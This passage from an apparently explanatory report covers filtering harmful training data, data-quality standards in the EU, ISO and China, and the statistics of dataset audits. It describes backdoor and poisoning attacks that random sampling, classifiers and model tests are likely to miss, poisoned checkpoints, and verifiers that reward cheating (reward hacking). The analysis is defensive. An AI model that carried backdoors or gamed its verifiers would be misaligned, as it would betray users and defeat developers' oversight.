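To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri computed how the model's internal activity changed when it began to comply, then ranked all the pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched that change. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the dataset, and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut harmful answers by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Swapping keeps the prompts and the size of the dataset the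 same, so the result is good evidence that the labels caused the problem. Besides removing contradictions, swapping turns each one into an example of the intended behaviour.

They also tried removing 3,000 and 12,000 pairs. Three amounts are too few to locate a threshold, and the effect of the amount removed is hard to isolate because the ranking should put the most harmful pairs first. The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every pair that included an answer from any of four models, out of the 20 that wrote the answers. If all 20 contributed equally, that would remove about 37% of the dataset, so part of the extra benefit could come from removing more data. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four models, and 84% was the best result among them.

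Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), had less success with broader habits. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples from its published training data, then tried to remove habits such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For nearly every habit except refusing harmful requests, this worked no better than removing examples at random. When they removed progressively more examples to reduce the habit of presenting both sides, it declined at about the same rate as with random removal.

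Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for the habit didn't reduce it. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the habits. Rosser and Lee think that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's answers elicits that character. Their explanation is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. It implies that a habit can survive the removal of every example that shows it, so a filtering study that finds no change doesn't prove that the bad data were harmless when the model first trained on them.

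Their methods did work when fine-tuning had introduced the problem. As a check, they trained the model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, after which it gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of standard questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing removals | Risky share of the remaining 6,000 | Misaligned answers |
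|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Changes in internal activity | 32% | 6.1% |
| Estimated influence on training | 29% | 12.2% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 24% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 3% | 0.0% |

Random removal left the risky share at 50% but still lowered misalignment by almost five points, which shows that shrinking a dataset can reduce misalignment by itself. The other rows broadly agree with the controlled mixtures, where misalignment on standard questions usually fell as the bad share did. The exception is the third row, which had fewer risky examples than the second but twice the misalignment, probably because some bad examples affect the model more than others. No dataset had a risky share between 3% and 24%, so the results don't show whether misalignment disappeared gradually or suddenly in that range. The ordinary conversations were also unrelated to finance,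 so a model could have learned to behave badly only on financial questions, as models did on sea-themed ones in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

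## Data quality standards and what an audit can guarantee

After filtering a dataset, a developer still has to decide whether it is clean enough to train on. Laws and technical standards give little help. European law requires data to be as free of errors as possible, and China sets numerical limits without publishing evidence for them. Random checks can confirm with little effort that the average share of bad examples is low, but they can't realistically rule out a few hundred poisoned documents in a large collection.

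### Rules without numbers

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the system's intended purpose. A recital to the Act extends this to labels. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, as amended in July 2026, sets no maximum error rate. The article also lets developers meet its criteria with a combination of datasets, so it doesn't clearly rule out a cluster of errors in one dataset.

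The article covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. A company training a general-purpose assistant has no duty under it unless the assistant counts as high-risk. The article also does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lawmakers postponed it in 2026, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses like those above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws.

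European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18284, to help developers comply. Its scope includes metrics for correctness and completeness, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. James Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, outlined a draft with separate sections on poisoned data and poisoned annotations, both referring to a companion standard on cybersecurity. The drafting committee aimed to send the data standard to the European Commission by 15 June 2026, before a public consultation, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed it as under development in July.

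The international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is further along, with its first five parts published. Part 2 covers measures of accuracy, completeness and consistency, among other qualities. ISO (2024) describes these measures as indicators that help organisations meet their own data quality objectives, so each organisation sets its own target. Part 3 covers quality management, and its scope statement in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) excludes detailed methods and metrics. A company could find that 4% of its labels are wrong, report the figure properly, and decide for itself whether that is acceptable.

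*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of poisoning and other attacks, along with possible defences, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST describes it as voluntary guidance, and it sets no pass mark for a dataset. SecurityWeek reported that NIST warned, when it published an earlier edition, that no foolproof protection existed.

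### China's 5% limit

China does set a numerical limit. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, bars developers from using any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, keeps the limit. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. Developers must test a random sample from each source before and after collecting data from it, then filter what they collect.

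Both documents also describe how to check the training data as a whole. People read at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and software checks at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be acceptable. The 2024 document made these checks requirements, whereas the 2025 standard lists them in an appendix of reference methods. Neither the 2024 document nor the parts of the 2025 standard that set these figures give evidence for them.

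The 5% limit also covers different flaws from most of those studied in alignment research. It applies to 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of violence, discrimination and copyright infringement. An example in which an assistant invents the contents of a file it couldn't open would probably pass. Training on some of the content that counts towards the limit, such as abusive forum posts, can make a model easier to detoxify later.

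The rules on labels are closer to what alignment training needs. The Standardization Administration of China requires developers to check a sample from each batch of ordinary labels and redo the batch if they find inaccuracies. A second person must approve every label meant to make a model safer. If labellers make independent errors on 5% of examples and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 1% of the labels will still be wrong. If an ambiguous guideline misled both labellers and reviewers, the review may catch none of the resulting errors.

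Leading AI companies don't appear to publish a limit on the number or share of bad examples in their own alignment data. OpenAI has published how often its labellers agree with each other, but this doesn't show how many bad examples the company would accept.

### What random checks can certify

A reviewer who checks *n* random examples from a dataset and finds none bad can claim, with 95% confidence, that the bad share is at most about 3/*n*. If the bad share ε were larger than that, the chance of finding no bad examples, (1 − ε)^n, would be below 5%. After 300 checks with no bad examples, the limit is 1%, which still allows 60 bad examples in a fine-tuning set of 6,000. Finding one bad example among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and finding three raises it to 2.6%.

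The table assumes that each check takes two minutes.

| Checks, all clean | Reading time | Largest bad share | Bad documents possible among 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 10,000 hours | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The first three columns are the same for any large dataset, so enforcing a limit on the share of items that fail takes relatively few checks. China's 4,000 checks are enough to estimate that share well. If exactly 4% of the sample fails, the true share is below about 4.5% with 95% confidence. But if an attacker had hidden 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the same 4,000 checks would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

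Reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents, or 1.2% of the dataset, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the attacker's. At two minutes each, that would take 40,000 hours, or around twenty years of full-time work for one person. The percentage is about the same for a dataset of any size, so a larger dataset means more work for reviewers, while the number of documents an attacker needs may stay the same.

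These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad example they check. If they miss half, up to 2% of the examples could still be bad after 300 clean checks. If every bad example looks harmless on its own, as the 90 questions matching Hitler's biography did, checking examples one at a time gives no assurance, however many are checked.

Software can scan every document, but when poisoned documents are rare, most of the ones it flags will be harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents would flag 100,000 of them in a collection of 100 million, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Even perfect data don't guarantee a clean model, because developers often start from a model that someone else trained. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned model checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can lead to attackers' code running on a user's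 machine.

### Limits on share, number and topic

A limit on the share of bad data suits damage that grows with the amount, such as the loss of general performance that Halder and colleagues measured. It is a poor guide to behaviour that depends on context, as the experiments on homeopathic learning showed.

A maximum number of poisoned examples fits backdoors better, and developers can enforce it on small datasets by reading every example. Reading 6,000 fine-tuning examples takes 200 hours, but pretraining datasets are too large to read in full. The right maximum is also unclear, because the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor varied with the behaviour, the batch size and the learning rate.

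Checking each topic or type of task against its own error limit catches concentrated errors with much less reading. Suppose 60 of 6,000 examples concern spreadsheets, and half of those reward an assistant for inventing a file's contents. These 30 bad examples are only 0.5% of the dataset, and a random check of 300 examples has a 21% chance of missing them all. A random check of five spreadsheet examples has a 97% chance of finding at least one.

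Checking a single topic saves work only if the developer knows which topic to suspect. Showing that no more than 1% of examples are harmful in each of 200 topics takes 300 clean checks per topic, or 60,000 in all. To be 95% confident about all 200 topics at once, reviewers need about 830 checks per topic, or 166,000. The harmful examples might also share something other than a topic, such as a user's name or an answer format. China's limit applies to each source, which helps if the flaw comes from one website or supplier but not if it is spread thinly over many.

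In reinforcement learning, developers can set limits for each task environment. This matters because a verifier that is accurate on average can still give cheating a higher reward than honest work in a few environments. Developers could run known honest and dishonest solutions through each environment's verifier and reject any environment where the dishonest ones earn more. This check would take far less compute than a full training run, but it would miss ways of cheating that nobody has thought of.

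### Checking for contradictions

Contradictory examples often look reasonable one at a time, so auditors have to compare them with each other. A set of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs, but software can match each example with the 20 most similar ones, leaving at most 200,000 pairs for a language model to check. Comparing examples from different sources is especially useful because two contractors may each label consistently but interpret the same guideline in opposite ways.

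Most of the remaining work requires human judgement. If 1% of the 200,000 pairs conflict, people have to resolve 2,000 conflicts, although clarifying the guideline once may settle many of them. The comparison can't detect an error that every source shares. It would also miss examples whose text contains no visible disagreement, such as the lists of numbers that trained a model to answer in German.

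### Testing the trained model

Developers can also test what the model has learned, regardless of its training data. A standard from the Standardization Administration of China includes a test that requires at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 or more questions to be free of listed risks. This test measures average behaviour, so a model with a backdoor could easily pass.

A more sensitive test would use new prompts that resemble the training data. Collecting 300 answers for each combination of 50 topics and 10 answer formats would produce 150,000 answers, which one model can write and another can judge. If all 300 answers for a combination are good, then probably fewer than 1% of answers to prompts of that kind are bad.

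Even this can miss a weak effect. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a 0.41% misalignment rate survived clean retraining, and a test with 300 answers would have had a 29% chance of missing it. No developer can try every trigger, and an early test may be misleading. For example, Hu and colleagues planted an agent backdoor that worked far more often after fine-tuning than before it.

Monitoring a model's internal features might reveal a problem before it shows up in the answers, as it did in GPT-4o, where a feature linked to misalignment became more active when 5% of the training data was bad. Once a company has trained a sparse autoencoder for its model, each further check takes little computation, though an outside auditor would need access to the model's internals. Developers would still have to decide which changes matter. If harmless training triggers a false alarm for one feature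 in 10,000, a set of 2.1 million features will produce about 210 false alarms. Researchers haven't established how much a feature's activity must rise before a developer should reject the data.

### Small trial runs

Trial runs measure how a model's behaviour changes with the amount of bad data, which none of the checks so far does. A developer can take a cleaned dataset, put back 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the removed examples, and train several models on each version. Training five models on each takes 25 runs. If the trial models have a tenth of the parameters and train on a tenth of the text, each run takes about 1% of the computation of the full training run, so all 25 take about a quarter of it. For fine-tuning, a developer may be able to run the trials at full size.

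Five models per version is still a small sample. If all five behave well, the chance that a sixth would fail could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Trials on small models can also be falsely reassuring, because a larger model can learn rarer facts and so might learn an error that the small ones didn't. The trials need to include all the data sources together, because a combination can cause harm that no source causes alone.

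A more basic limitation is that developers can vary the amount of a flaw only if someone has already found it. An undetected backdoor stays in every version of the dataset, including the one labelled 0%. Trial runs are therefore a good way to choose how strictly to filter a known problem, but they are poor at finding unknown ones.

### How strict a limit should be

If errors are random, strict limits on them can waste effort. Suppose 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are flipped at random. By Angluin and Laird's formula, about 2,350 more examples with the same error rate would make up for the flips. Writing and labelling these at five minutes each would take just under 200 hours, while reviewing the original 10,000 at two minutes each would take over 330. Strict filters also discard good examples, and in experiments with image classifiers, losing correct examples did more harm than adding randomly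 labelled ones.

This reasoning fails if the errors are systematic. Labellers who misread a guideline will probably misread it again in the next 2,350 examples, so those examples will reinforce the wrong rule. Krestnikov's language models were likewise robust mainly to random errors. A developer therefore has to check what kind of errors the dataset contains before using experiments with random noise to justify a loose limit.

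Even a small audit can provide evidence of whether errors are systematic. Suppose 300 checks turn up three errors in a dataset with 20 equally common topics. If errors were scattered at random, there would be only a 1 in 400 chance that all three fell on the same topic. Three errors on one topic are therefore a stronger sign of a systematic problem than six errors on six different topics, even though six errors suggest a higher overall error rate. Reviewers should judge examples against the intended behaviour, because if they rely on the guideline that confused the labellers, they may make the same mistake and find no errors.
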